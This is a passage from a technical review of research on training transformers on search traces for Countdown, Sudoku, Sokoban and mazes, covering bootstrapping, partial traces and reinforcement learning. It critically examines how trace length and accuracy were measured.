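The solution-only model solved most of its problems within ten attempts, which it could not have done by guessing blindly among up to 1,152 sequences. It must have learned from the correct answers which combinations of numbers and operations tend to lead to a target. Training on depth-first traces encourages this less, because most of the tokens describe moves that lead nowhere, and a model has to repeat those moves to predict the tokens correctly.

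### Better traces and bigger models

If the trace-trained model inherits the faults of its training data, better searches should produce a better model. Qin and colleagues looked for a better search on Countdown, but found none that was clearly best. Narrow breadth-first searches are short but often miss the solution, and widening them reduces the misses but takes many more tokens. Depth-first search sometimes prunes the correct path and stops early, which leaves a group of short failed traces in the data.

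They then followed Gandhi and colleagues in training a model on a mixture of strategies, this time 32 breadth-first and depth-first ones. It did better than the model trained on depth-first search alone and came close to, but did not exceed, the score that the programs themselves achieved with the same number of tokens. If the model had learned to pick the right strategy for each problem, it could have beaten the programs, which follow an assigned strategy regardless of the problem. The gain therefore seems to come from better training data rather than from skill in combining strategies. The mixture-trained model still did not overtake the solution-only model. Leaving one step of the search out of the written trace helped more, and brought a trace-trained model level with the solution-only model.

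The effect of model size follows the same pattern. Qin and colleagues trained models with 3, 17, 38 and 144 million parameters. On Countdown, the solution-only models improved with size but the trace-trained models did not, so the gap between them widened. The 17-million-parameter trace-trained model was already close to the 57% that depth-first search achieves, and a larger network can only copy the same search more exactly. On Sudoku, both kinds of model improved with size, because the search solves nearly every board and none of the models came near that level.

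Searchformer's models had no such limit, because A* always finds the best path. For a model trained on imperfect searches, imitating the searches accurately is a different goal from achieving high plan accuracy, and next-token training rewards only accurate imitation.

### Why Sudoku favours backtracking

Qin and colleagues explain the opposite results by the depth of the search tree. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku board has about 60 cells to fill. A simple calculation shows why depth could matter. Suppose a problem has $k$ stages and each guess at a stage is right with probability $p$. A model that writes complete answers from scratch needs all $k$ guesses to be right at once, which takes an average of

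$$\frac{1}{p^k}$$

attempts. A search that can confirm each stage before it moves on needs only $k/p$ guesses in total. With $p = 1/4$ and two stages, that is 16 complete answers against 8 single guesses. With six stages, it is 4,096 complete answers against 24 guesses.

To test their explanation, Qin and colleagues made Countdown deeper by joining two problems. The player gets eight numbers and has to make the fifth from the first four, then make the target from the last four. In their example, the numbers are 22, 77, 24, 48, 31, 12, 36 and 35, and the target is 96. The first four numbers make 31 (77 − 22 = 55, 48 − 24 = 24, 55 − 24 = 31), and the last four make 96 (35 − 31 = 4, 36 − 12 = 24, 4 × 24 = 96). On these problems, the solution-only model had a smaller lead, and at some budgets the trace-trained model overtook it.

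They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells on each board. With 38 million parameters, the trace-trained model's lead was smaller on these boards. With 17 million parameters, the two kinds of model were close on both versions of the game, and there was no clear trend.

These experiments support the explanation, but the joined Countdown problems also differ from the originals in having a halfway point that the model can check. Once the model has made 31, the first half is correct, and it can keep that half while it works on the rest. An ordinary Countdown search has no such check until only one number is left. Sudoku also provides feedback along the way, since a wrong digit often leaves another cell with no options before the board is full.

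Early feedback may therefore matter more than depth. In the calculation above, the search has an advantage only because it can confirm each stage separately. A Countdown game with more numbers and no intermediate target would help separate the effects of depth and feedback, since it would be deeper but offer no extra feedback. Qin and colleagues avoided this version because there are 46,080 sequences with five numbers.

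### One attempt or equal compute

Gandhi and colleagues found that one long search beats one short answer on Countdown, and Qin and colleagues found that many short answers beat one long search. These findings are compatible because a solution-only model improves quickly with more attempts. If it had a 25.73% chance of solving each problem, three independent attempts would solve 59% of them, more than the trace-trained model's 51.27%. In reality it would need more than three attempts, because its chances are much better on some problems than on others, and repeated attempts at the hard ones add little.

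Differences in how long the solution-only models were trained may also have contributed. Gandhi and colleagues gave both models the same number of training steps, while Qin and colleagues trained each until its loss levelled off. If Gandhi and colleagues' solution-only model would have improved with more training, their comparison overstates the advantage of traces, even when each model gets only one attempt.

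Even at equal compute, best-of-n needs a way to pick out the correct answer. On Countdown, a short program can do this. When Qin and colleagues instead chose the solution-only model's most frequent answer, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt. A trace-trained model compares each result with the target as it writes, so it can recognise a solution without outside help if its arithmetic is right.

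## Does a shorter trace mean a better search?

A model trained to copy a search algorithm also copies its unnecessary steps. In the second stage of Searchformer, Lehnert and colleagues tried to remove some of these steps by fine-tuning their Sokoban model on the shortest successful traces it had generated. After three rounds of this method, called search dynamics bootstrapping, the model's traces were about a quarter shorter than those of A*. Lehnert and colleagues take this reduction as evidence that the model had found a better way to search.

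A trace can shrink for at least three reasons. The model may choose better states to expand and so reach the goal after expanding fewer. It may expand as many states but leave out bookkeeping, such as the cost values. Or it may do part of the search in its activations and write down only the rest. A shorter trace alone therefore can't show that a model has learned a better heuristic.

### Fine-tuning on the shortest traces

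Lehnert and colleagues started from their 45-million-parameter model, which they had trained on A* traces with random tie-breaking. Each round of bootstrapping has four steps:

1. Sample 32 responses from the model for every training puzzle.
2. Among the responses that end in an optimal plan, find the one with the fewest tokens.
3. If it is shorter than the original A* trace for that puzzle, put it in the new training set. Otherwise, reuse the original.
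4. Fine-tune the model on the new set for 10,000 steps, then start again with the fine-tuned model.

With 100,000 training puzzles, a round takes 3.2 million sampled responses. The table gives the results on 200 new puzzles. A length ratio above 1 means the model's traces are shorter than those of A*.

| Model | Optimal plan in 64 attempts | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before bootstrapping | 90.8% | 0.919 |
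| After round 1 | 93.5% | 1.062 |
| After round 2 | 93.4% | 1.181 |
| After round 3 | 93.7% | 1.343 |

The traces got shorter in every round, but nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the first round. The improvement is about six puzzles, and the first and last accuracy figures each have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Lehnert and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model fine-tuned for another 10,000 steps on the original traces, which would have shown how much.

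### What the length ratio measures

For $N$ test puzzles, the formula in the paper's appendix amounts to

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\left(s_1\,\frac{A_1}{M_1} + s_2\,\frac{A_2}{M_2} + \dots + s_N\,\frac{A_N}{M_N}\right)$$

where $M_j$ is the length of the model's shortest trace for puzzle $j$ and $A_j$ is the length of the A* trace. In the version shown in the table, $s_j$ is 1 if the model found an optimal plan and 0 if it did not. A second version accepts any correct plan.

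The printed formula counts every failed puzzle as a zero, but according to the accompanying text, the average covers only puzzles with a plan. The text is probably right. If failures counted as zeros, the second version of the ratio could not be lower than the first, because it accepts more plans. But it is lower for every model (1.292 against 1.343 after the third round).

Taking the shortest of 64 traces could also make the model's search look more efficient than it is. A model that imitated A* perfectly would sometimes break ties luckily, so its shortest trace would be shorter than a typical A* run. But the model scored only 0.919 before bootstrapping, so A* probably benefited from repeated runs as well.

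Lehnert and colleagues used a different measure to calculate the headline saving of 26.8%. For each puzzle, they averaged the lengths of all responses that ended in an optimal plan, then averaged over puzzles and compared the result with A*. A ratio of 1.343 corresponds to a saving of roughly 25%, so the two measures give fairly similar results.

### Fewer steps than which A*?

Searchformer's baseline is A* with a simple heuristic, the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest dock. This heuristic can match both boxes to the same dock, and it doesn't account for walls, the worker's moves, or boxes stuck in corners. A better heuristic would shorten the A* searches too.

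The random tie-breaking also puts A* at a disadvantage. Let $C^*$ be the cost of an optimal plan. With a consistent heuristic such as this one, A* must expand every reachable state with $f < C^*$, however it breaks ties. Tie-breaking affects only how many states with $f = C^*$ it expands before it reaches the goal. Choosing the tied state with the lowest $h$ is a common way to reduce that number. A model could easily learn this rule from traces where the random choices happened to keep the search short, since $h$ appears on every line. It would then write shorter traces while still running A*.

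Lehnert and colleagues did not compare Searchformer with an A* that uses this rule. They also did not report whether Searchformer skips states with $f < C^*$. Skipping such states would be clear evidence that it no longer follows A*.

The length figures exclude the puzzles that Searchformer failed to solve in 64 attempts, whereas A* solves all of them. A shorter trace can also take longer to produce, because each token takes tens of millions of arithmetic operations in a network of this size, while an ordinary program can carry out a step of A* with a few additions and comparisons. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple solvers handle these puzzles easily.

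### The same method, measured again

Su and colleagues measured bootstrapped Searchformer models on 1,000 Sokoban puzzles and found a much smaller effect. The average trace was 3,600 tokens before bootstrapping, then 3,785 after the first round, 3,507 after the second and 3,283 after the third. The first round made traces longer, and all three together shortened them by only 9%.

The two groups averaged over different sets of responses. Lehnert and colleagues included only responses with an optimal plan, while Su and colleagues included all 64 responses to every puzzle. Suppose that 60% of responses succeed, both before and after bootstrapping:

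| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful responses | 3,000 tokens | 2,200 tokens | −27% |
| Failed responses | 4,500 tokens | 4,900 tokens | +9% |
| All responses | 3,600 tokens | 3,280 tokens | −9% |

These numbers are invented, apart from the starting average, but they show that both published results could be true of the same model. Bootstrapping selects for short successes and doesn't directly affect the length of failures. The groups' test puzzles also differed, and the models may have come from different training runs, so the choice of average may not explain the whole gap.

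For someone using the model, the most relevant figure is the expected number of tokens per solved puzzle, including tokens from failed attempts. This is the average length of all responses divided by the share that succeed.

Su and colleagues' figures also show a benefit that has little to do with length. The model became more reliable, as the share of puzzles with at least three optimal plans in 64 attempts rose from 84.4% to 91.4%. However, its correct plans became less varied, falling from 2.91 to 2.48 different plans per puzzle.

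How length is summarized also matters for language models. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked a model over about 55 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The mean response length fell from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct answer so far fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000. The paper takes the second drop as a sign that the model rapidly learned to be concise. But a running minimum can never rise, and more samples would tend to lower it even if the model never changed.

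### What a model can learn from lucky traces

Selection alone makes the training traces shorter. Suppose the 32 traces for a puzzle differ only in how the model broke ties, and their lengths follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected length of the shortest is then about

$$\mu - 2.07\,\sigma$$

If $\sigma$ is 10% of the mean, the selected traces are about 21% shorter than average, even though the model has not improved. The real effect is probably slightly smaller, because only responses that end in an optimal plan qualify for selection. Before bootstrapping, about 56% of responses on test puzzles did so. At that rate, about 18 of the 32 would qualify, and the shortest of 18 lies about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean.

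On a new puzzle, the model generates its trace without best-of-32 selection. If it couldn't distinguish good tie-breaks from bad ones, its traces would return to an average length of $\mu$. Shorter traces on unseen puzzles therefore show that the model has learned to predict something about which choices shorten the search. It could have learned facts about Sokoban, such as which pushes leave a box stuck, or just the rule of preferring a low $h$.

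The model could also learn to leave lines out. The selection step checks that the plan is optimal but not that the trace is valid. If a response skips a few `create` lines by mistake and still reaches an optimal plan, it is shorter than a complete trace and more likely to enter the next training set. Su and colleagues describe Searchformer's traces as "sketching the search process".

### Dualformer: leaving out parts of the trace

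That observation was one reason Su and colleagues built Dualformer, which trains on deliberately incomplete traces. Each time a training example comes up, the training program randomly picks one of five versions of its trace. The 3×3 maze from earlier, whose full trace has nine lines of five tokens, shows how much each version removes.

| Level | What the program removes | Tokens left in the 3×3 trace | Share of maze examples |
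|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 45 | 45% |
| 1 | All `close` lines | 25 | 16.7% |
| 2 | The costs as well | 15 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 30% of the `create` lines as well, at random | about 10 | 16.7% |
| 4 | The whole trace | 0 | 5% |

The user can choose a mode through the first token of the response. If it is `create`, the model writes a trace and then a plan (slow mode). If it is `plan`, the model writes the plan immediately (fast mode). In auto mode, the model generates the first token itself. These are the results on 30×30 mazes, for models with 15 million parameters:

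| Model | 1 of 64 optimal | 3 of 64 optimal | Average trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-trained | 93.3% | 82.4% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 93.2% | 854 |
| Dualformer, auto | 96.6% | 92.1% | 617 |
| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | 66.0% | none |
| Solution-only | 30.0% | 26.0% | none |

In slow mode, Dualformer beats the ordinary trace-trained model, and its traces are 44% shorter. The paper's abstract describes this as 45.5% fewer "reasoning steps", but the measurements are in tokens, and most of the dropping removes no search steps. A Level 2 trace lists the same cells as the full trace, in the order A* found them.

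#### How much shorter should the traces be?

Dualformer's slow-mode traces would be shorter than full traces even if it only reproduced its training mix. A* creates every cell before closing it, so at most half the lines in a full trace are `close` lines. Level 1 therefore leaves at least 50% of the tokens, Level 2 at least 30% and Level 3 at least 21%. Weighting the levels by their shares of the training data gives an expected average of at least 65% of the full length. The measured averages are lower, between 49% and 56% for the four maze sizes.

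Dualformer might have found a better search, but the training objective offers a simpler explanation. Searchformer's objective gives more weight to tokens in short responses. If Su and colleagues kept this weighting, the model learns to write each version with a probability of

$$q_k \propto \frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of level $k$ in the training data and $m_k$ is the length of the response. If a 30×30 plan takes about 150 tokens, slow-mode traces should average about 48% of the full length, and about 24% of auto-mode responses should contain no trace. The measured length is 56%. Auto mode's average is 28% below slow mode's, as if the model skipped the trace in 28% of its responses.

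On Sokoban, the average length falls from 1,482 tokens in slow mode to 494 in auto mode, as if the model skipped the trace two times out of three. Only 5% of its training examples had no trace, so the model is not just reproducing the training mix. The weighting would push it towards skipping the trace, since a Sokoban trace is many times longer than a plan.

This rough calculation suggests that Dualformer's shorter traces don't require a better search. It doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy, but a shorter trace gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, and seeing the same maze in several versions may help it generalise. Its answers are also more varied, with 25.8 different correct plans per 30×30 maze compared with 7.6, which helps when only one of 64 attempts has to succeed.

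#### Better answers without a trace

In fast mode, Dualformer writes no search trace, yet it solves 80% of the 30×30 mazes optimally, compared with 30% for a solution-only model of the same size. Dualformer has no extra tokens to compute with in this mode, so the advantage must come from what it learned in training. This supports one possible explanation for the success of swapped traces, that writing traces gives a network useful practice with mazes.

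Simply mixing complete traces with bare solutions did not work as well. Su and colleagues tried six such mixtures, with 5% to 80% bare solutions, and Dualformer found optimal plans more often than the models trained on any of them, in both modes. The partial traces may help because they make the model work out information that a complete trace would provide. Without costs in the text, for example, the model has to track distances internally to predict the next cell.

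### Skipping the last step of a search

Qin and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can do part of a search internally. They suspected that their Countdown model could look one move ahead without writing the move down, so they removed the last step of the search from its depth-first traces and trained a new model on the shortened traces.

The last step takes up a lot of text, even though the reasoning is easy. In one printed trace, 20 of the 35 lines deal with states in which only two numbers remain. Two numbers can produce at most four useful results: their sum, difference, product and quotient. A network can plausibly check all four against the target in parallel.

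With up to 4,096 tokens, the model trained on shortened traces solved 124 of 200 problems, compared with 102 for the original, which is how it drew level with the solution-only model. Qin and colleagues write that it solves a superset of the original model's problems, but their own table contradicts this:

| | Shortened traces: solved | Shortened traces: not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces: solved | 83 | 19 |
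| Full traces: not solved | 41 | 57 |

The new model missed 19 problems that the original had solved. A split of 41 to 19 is unlikely to be chance, so the shorter traces did help overall, but the new model did not keep all of the original's abilities.

Here the trace became shorter because the model took over a step of the search. The same depth-first algorithm still determined which states to explore. The model scored 62%, slightly above the algorithm's 57%, but with 200 problems this difference could easily be due to chance.

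### What happens when more steps move inside

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model has to do internally all the steps it used to write out. Their tasks involve simple machines whose next state depends on the current state and the next input, such as a counter that adds up numbers modulo 7. They first trained transformers to write every intermediate state, then removed the written states from the training data one at a time until only the final answer was left.

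Transformers trained on answers alone failed to learn these tasks. After training that gradually removed the intermediate states, many four-layer transformers correctly answered new sequences of 15 to 25 steps without writing any of those states. Some runs succeeded with a single layer, so the network can't have been carrying out one step per layer. For a fixed number of parameters, wide networks also did better than deep ones. Tsilivis and colleagues think the network finds a parallel shortcut to the answer.

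These shortcuts were less robust than the written steps. Models that wrote every state did nearly as well on sequences from a different distribution, while those that did the steps internally often failed. Accuracy on unfamiliar sequences fell as models wrote fewer states.

Tsilivis and colleagues also found that gradual removal was unnecessary. A single model trained on a fixed mixture of shorter and longer versions, with a hint about how long the answer should be, could learn both to answer directly and to write every step. Dualformer is trained in a similar way, with the first token as the hint, so its fast mode may also depend on shortcuts that suit the mazes it trained on. This remains open because Su and colleagues report tests on unfamiliar mazes only for slow mode.

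*Position* similarly argues that methods for shortening language models' reasoning are better understood as overtraining on a particular distribution of problems. This could also apply to Searchformer. All its test puzzles came from the same generator as its training puzzles, so the tests could not distinguish a generally better search from strategies that work only for two boxes on a 7×7 grid.

Problem size also limits how much of the search a model can do without writing it out. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models can internalise the search on small mazes, but that as the mazes grow, they fall behind models that write it out.

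#### Denser steps

A trace can also get shorter because each step contains more. In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the early part of each trace with codes learned by a separate network, using one code for every 16 tokens. They did this for A* traces from a maze with keys and locked doors, and for language models' written reasoning. Across their tasks, traces became 17% shorter on average. In the notation of the simpler mazes, one code would replace about three lines. There are 1,024 possible codes, so each carries at most ten bits and can't preserve every detail of the text it replaces unless the prompt makes much of that text predictable.

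Other models pass a vector of activations from one intermediate step to the next instead of writing symbols. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studies this on the problem of deciding which points in a graph can be reached from a starting point. One vector can represent several search frontiers at once, so a single step can advance all of them, as in breadth-first search. A two-layer transformer with such steps outperformed a twelve-layer one that wrote its steps as tokens. It learned this parallel search from optimal paths, without any record of the other branches.

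*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains such steps using only the final answers, starting with easy graphs and moving to harder ones. It argues that prescribing the intermediate states could tie a model to an inferior method. In these models, a short sequence of steps may contain more search than a long written trace, because the network explores many branches in each step.

### Telling the causes apart

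When a model still writes recognisable search steps, a program could distinguish the three causes by replaying the trace and counting expanded states as well as tokens.

| Cause of the shorter trace | States expanded in the text | Tokens per expanded state | Result of replaying the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better choices | Fewer | Unchanged | Every step is legal |
| Bookkeeping left out | Unchanged | Fewer | Gaps that a program can fill without searching |
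| Steps moved inside the network | Fewer | Roughly unchanged | Gaps that a program can fill only by searching |

Lehnert and colleagues report only the total lengths of Searchformer's traces, but the traces would suit this analysis well because they keep the original format, including the costs. A validator like the one Valmeekam and colleagues built for mazes could check whether every state the model closes was on the frontier. If the traces are legal and the only missing expansions have $f = C^*$, the model has learned better tie-breaking. If it also skips states with $f < C^*$ and still finds optimal plans, it has learned something that A* with this heuristic can't do.

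Better choices would still be hard to separate fully from internal steps, because a network might produce a short, legal trace either by recognising a good state from its appearance or by looking several moves ahead before choosing. One test would be to vary how many moves pass before the consequences of a bad choice appear. A network that looks ahead a fixed number of moves should start to choose badly when the consequences lie beyond that distance.

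Researchers have begun making similar counts for language models, where steps are harder to define. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) tracks the share of reasoning steps that contribute nothing to the final derivation. With its training method, both this share and the total number of steps fell, which suggests that the models were dropping unused steps.

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) counted phrases that indicate particular behaviours in a model trained with a penalty on length. Repetitions fell from 269.3 to 125.9 on average and signs of exploration from 82.9 to 43.2, which the paper describes as selective compression. But the responses shrank to 49% of their original length, so both behaviours were about as frequent per token as before.

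## Can reward turn imitation into new search strategies?

A model that copies depth-first search on Countdown has little chance of beating depth-first search. Search dynamics bootstrapping let models depart somewhat from the original algorithm by favouring short traces that succeeded. Other researchers have gone further by rewarding trace-trained models for correct answers, which leaves the models free to write any trace that leads to one. Accuracy rose in all the main experiments, but it is less clear that the models also search better. On mazes, one model's plans improved while its traces became much less valid.

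### Three ways to reward a correct answer

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is the simplest method. The model writes traces for training problems, a program discards the ones that fail, and the model fine-tunes on the rest. Searchformer's bootstrapping works the same way but also selects for short traces. In each round, Gandhi and colleagues collected 100,000 successful traces and fine-tuned the original model on them.

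APA (Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment) adds a second copy of the model, which learns to predict from an unfinished trace how much reward the finished one will earn. A token that leads to more reward than predicted has a positive *advantage* $A$. Training then pushes the model towards

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + \frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}$$

where $a$ is the next token, $s$ is the text so far, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier version of the model, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the new model must stay to it. Gandhi and colleagues rewarded correctness and also took the length of the trace into account.

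GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) needs no second network. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct and a correct one receives a reward of 1, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a wrong line in a successful trace gets as much credit as a right one. If all 16 responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

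### 36% or 4%?

The gains on Stream of Search were modest. The model initially solved 51.27% of the new problems. Three rounds of STaR raised this by about five percentage points, and APA raised it by about six.

People often quote a larger figure from the abstract, that the fine-tuned models solve 36% of previously unsolved problems. Gandhi and colleagues ran only one of their twelve strategies on each training problem and counted the problem as unsolved if that strategy failed. Another of the twelve might have solved many of these problems.

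A rough calculation shows how unremarkable 36% could be. Let $p$ be the share of the twelve strategies that solve a given problem. If one randomly chosen strategy has failed, the chance that a second random choice succeeds is, over all problems,

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}$$

The average of $p$ is about 0.57. The second choice would solve 57% of these problems if the strategies succeeded independently of one another, and none if they all failed on the same ones. If $p$ had a standard deviation of 0.30, which is quite plausible, the second choice would solve 36%. So trying another of the old strategies might do as well.

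The more relevant test used 10,000 problems that all twelve strategies fail to solve. The fine-tuned models solved about 4% of them. A model that solves one of these problems must have departed from all twelve strategies at some point, but it need not have found a better one. The programs prune by fixed rules, so a model that starts with one strategy and drifts into another will visit states that neither would have reached, and occasionally one of those states leads to the target. Both sets of problems also came from the training data, which STaR used to generate its new traces, so the models may have been fine-tuned on their own solutions to some of them.

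Gandhi and colleagues write only that the models are "potentially discovering novel heuristics". Both fine-tuned models visited more of the states favoured by the multiply heuristic, but that heuristic was already in the training data, so this looks like a shift between taught strategies. The APA model also overlapped less with the programs overall, which is better evidence of something new. However, both models also made fewer arithmetic errors. The original model made 2.2 per trace, so better arithmetic, rather than a new strategy, could account for part of the gain.

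### Past the ceiling of depth-first search

Qin and colleagues had a cleaner starting point, because their Countdown model learned from a single strategy. They ran GRPO on the problems it had already trained on. With 4,096 tokens, the model went from solving 51% of the 200 test problems to solving nearly 70%, while the depth-first search it was trained to imitate solves 57%. That lead is too large to be chance, and a perfect copy of the search would have solved only 57%.

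They conclude that the model discovered new search strategies because, after GRPO, the set of problems it solves within a given number of mistakes overlaps less with the set that depth-first search solves. Some of this drop is automatic, since the model now solves more problems than depth-first search does. The model also often makes a different number of mistakes from depth-first search on the same problem, which is more convincing evidence.

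It is unclear what the new strategy is, and it could be very simple. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so there was no benefit to stopping early, as depth-first search does when it has pruned the correct branch. The model may have learned to prune less and search longer. Searches that fail this way are short, so the model would have room to continue even within the smallest budget of 1,024 tokens, which fits the finding that accuracy rose at every budget. This would improve the search, but a programmer could do the same by loosening the pruning rule.

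GRPO had a different effect on the solution-only model. Its first-attempt accuracy rose to 42.5%, or 82 of 200 problems (the paper gives both figures, but 82 of 200 is 41%). Before GRPO, the model could already solve all 82 within 64 attempts, so GRPO seems to have made answers the model could already produce much more likely. The model's answers also became less varied, and extra attempts helped much less than before.

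The difference makes sense because a solution-only response contains a single guess, so a model gets the most reward by putting all the probability on the best one. A search trace contains many guesses, and a model gets more reward if they differ from one another. GRPO can therefore make the trace-trained model's responses more alike without reducing the number of possibilities each response explores.

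The same explanation could still apply to the trace-trained model. It might already have been able to solve 70% of the problems if it had written several traces for each, in which case GRPO only made its better searches more frequent. Qin and colleagues report the effect of repeated attempts for the solution-only model but not for the trace-trained one.

### Putting pieces of the answer into a failed search

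Reward can't teach a model to solve a problem if all the model's attempts fail. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) gets around this by inserting steps of a known solution into the model's own failed searches.

Moon and colleagues first tried giving a Stream of Search model the beginning of the solution as a hint. The model solved 73% of training problems when given one correct move and 92% when given two. But unlike ordinary searches, the resulting traces go straight to the right states. The model assigned these traces a low probability, and the researchers worried that training on them would damage its ability to search.

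Guided stream of search hides the hint among the model's mistakes:

1. Let the model search until it fails.
2. Find the last correct state it reached, and pick at random one of the wrong moves it explored from there.
3. Replace that move with the correct one, and delete everything after it.
4. Let the model continue from the edited trace, and repeat if it fails again.

In an example from the slides for a later version, the numbers are 84, 2, 14 and 15 and the target is 26. The solution is 84 − 2 × (14 + 15). The model's search fails after several wrong first moves. The procedure replaces one of them with 14 + 15 = 29, and the model continues with 84, 2 and 29 but reaches only 13 and 57. A second edit would insert 2 × 29 = 58, leaving only 84 − 58 = 26 to find. The finished trace contains real dead ends followed by a recovery.

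After three rounds of fine-tuning on such traces, a 250-million-parameter model gained 13 percentage points. Moon and colleagues then applied PPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like APA, uses a value network, and the total gain reached 20 points. The final model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% of problems with new targets. PPO without the guided traces reached about 65%, and a round of STaR beforehand did not improve that result.

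Moon and colleagues also gave the model a bonus during PPO for each correct intermediate state it explored. The bonus used the same information as the guided traces but gained less than one point, probably because it only has an effect when the model already visits the correct state, whereas the guided traces show the model that state.

The clearest evidence on whether fine-tuning extends what a model can find is in a later version of the work, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*. Moon, Park and Song trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on search traces and counted how many problems it solved within a given number of attempts. The plain self-training in the table is essentially STaR.

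| Attempts (familiar targets) | Before fine-tuning | Plain self-training | Guided self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3% | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 71.3% | 84.6% |
| 32 | 77.1% | 76.6% | 96.8% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning help equally on the first attempt. Within 32 attempts, the model solves no more problems after plain self-training than it does without fine-tuning, so plain self-training only made it more consistent. After guided self-training, it solves nearly all of them, and the results with new targets are almost identical. The extra ability came from solutions supplied to the model, so guided self-training is a better way to teach search, but it doesn't show a model discovering something through reward.

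The table also casts some doubt on Qin and colleagues' interpretation. Their model's 70% after GRPO is below the 77% that the model in the table reached within 32 attempts before any fine-tuning. The two models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a trace-trained model can evidently solve many problems in repeated attempts that it misses in a single one. Plain self-training isn't always so limited, though. On a set of programming problems, it raised the share that a larger language model solved within 32 attempts from 25.8% to 30.4%.

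### Better plans after worse traces

In Countdown, the winning moves have to appear in the search trace, but in the maze experiments the plan comes after the trace, so a reward for correct plans does not directly depend on what the trace contains. Valmeekam and colleagues ran GRPO on their maze models, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model had trained on and 16 responses per maze.

The Searchformer-style model's plans got much better, but its traces got worse. The last two columns can be derived from the published figures because the validator accepts a trace only if the plan matches it.

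| GRPO checkpoint | Correct plans | Correct plans that had a valid trace | Mazes with a valid trace and a correct plan | Correct plans when the response had an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 46% | 20% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 54% | 62% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 39% | 82% |

Validity among correct plans can fall simply because the model now solves mazes on which it used to fail, and up to checkpoint 70 this is what happened. The share of mazes with a valid trace and a correct plan actually rose. After that it fell below its starting level, so the model must have stopped writing valid traces on some mazes where it had previously managed to. (The paper's text says that validity dropped to the mid-50% range, but its table shows 43% to 52% across the five kinds of maze.)

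The last column shows that before GRPO, the model usually failed to reach the goal when its trace contained an error. By the end of GRPO, it reached the goal in four out of five such cases, so its plans had become much less dependent on a complete and legal A* trace.

The GRPO model's traces may still have been meaningful, since they seem to describe the right maze. Across all five kinds of maze, the share of responses whose first error was closing a cell not in the frontier rose from 18% to 40%, while the share whose first error was creating a wall cell fell from 3.3% to 1.2%. A model that skipped some `create` lines but otherwise searched as before would produce this pattern. For a model trained on swapped traces, creating a wall cell is the first error in about a third of responses. The validator records only the first error, so it would miss any wall cells created later in the trace.

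The Wilson-trained model showed no such decline. Its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the validity of its traces stayed near 98%. It still solved none of the mazes with loops. GRPO used only Wilson mazes, which have no loops, so training never rewarded the missing part of A*.

#### What reward does to a mixture

Valmeekam and colleagues also applied GRPO to the models trained on swapped traces. The Wilson-trained model rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and from 52.6% to 81.9% on depth-first mazes, but its traces were invalid both before and after. A large gain from reward is therefore not evidence that the search in the text has improved, since these models' text contained no relevant search before GRPO.

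The models trained on partly swapped data are more informative, because they had learned to produce plans both with and without a relevant trace.

| Share of training traces swapped | Correct plans, before and after GRPO | Correct plans that had a valid trace, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

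At the two extremes, GRPO strengthened whichever kind of trace, valid or invalid, was already more common among the correct answers. The half-swapped model doesn't fit this pattern, because its trace validity fell even though most of its correct plans followed valid traces. The Searchformer-style model started from almost the same validity, 81.1%, and its validity also fell.

A possible explanation is that the model can turn a failure into a success in two ways. It can write the trace without errors, which takes hundreds of correct lines in a row, or it can learn to find the path despite an error. The second way may be easier if the model can already solve some mazes without a valid trace. Nearly all of the Wilson-trained model's correct plans followed valid traces, so GRPO had almost no successes of the second kind to build on.

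### What would count as a discovery

When a trained model departs from the algorithm it learned, it may have found a better search, or the trace it writes may no longer describe the search that produces its answer. Higher accuracy and lower overlap with the original algorithm are consistent with both explanations. Qin and colleagues treat lower overlap as a sign of discovery, while Valmeekam and colleagues treat it as a sign that the meaning of the trace does not matter.

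If the model has a new strategy, a researcher should be able to study its traces on one set of problems, write a program that chooses states by the same rule, and test it on another set. The program should predict which state the model visits next and solve more problems than the original algorithm. On Countdown, the first program to try would be depth-first search with looser pruning. If it solved 70% of the problems and visited the same states as Qin and colleagues' model, the discovery would be real but quite small.

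The experiment also needs a control that samples the pre-GRPO model repeatedly. If that model could already solve the same problems within 64 traces, reward has only made existing good searches more frequent. Solving problems that the old model never solved in hundreds of attempts would be much stronger evidence of a new search strategy.

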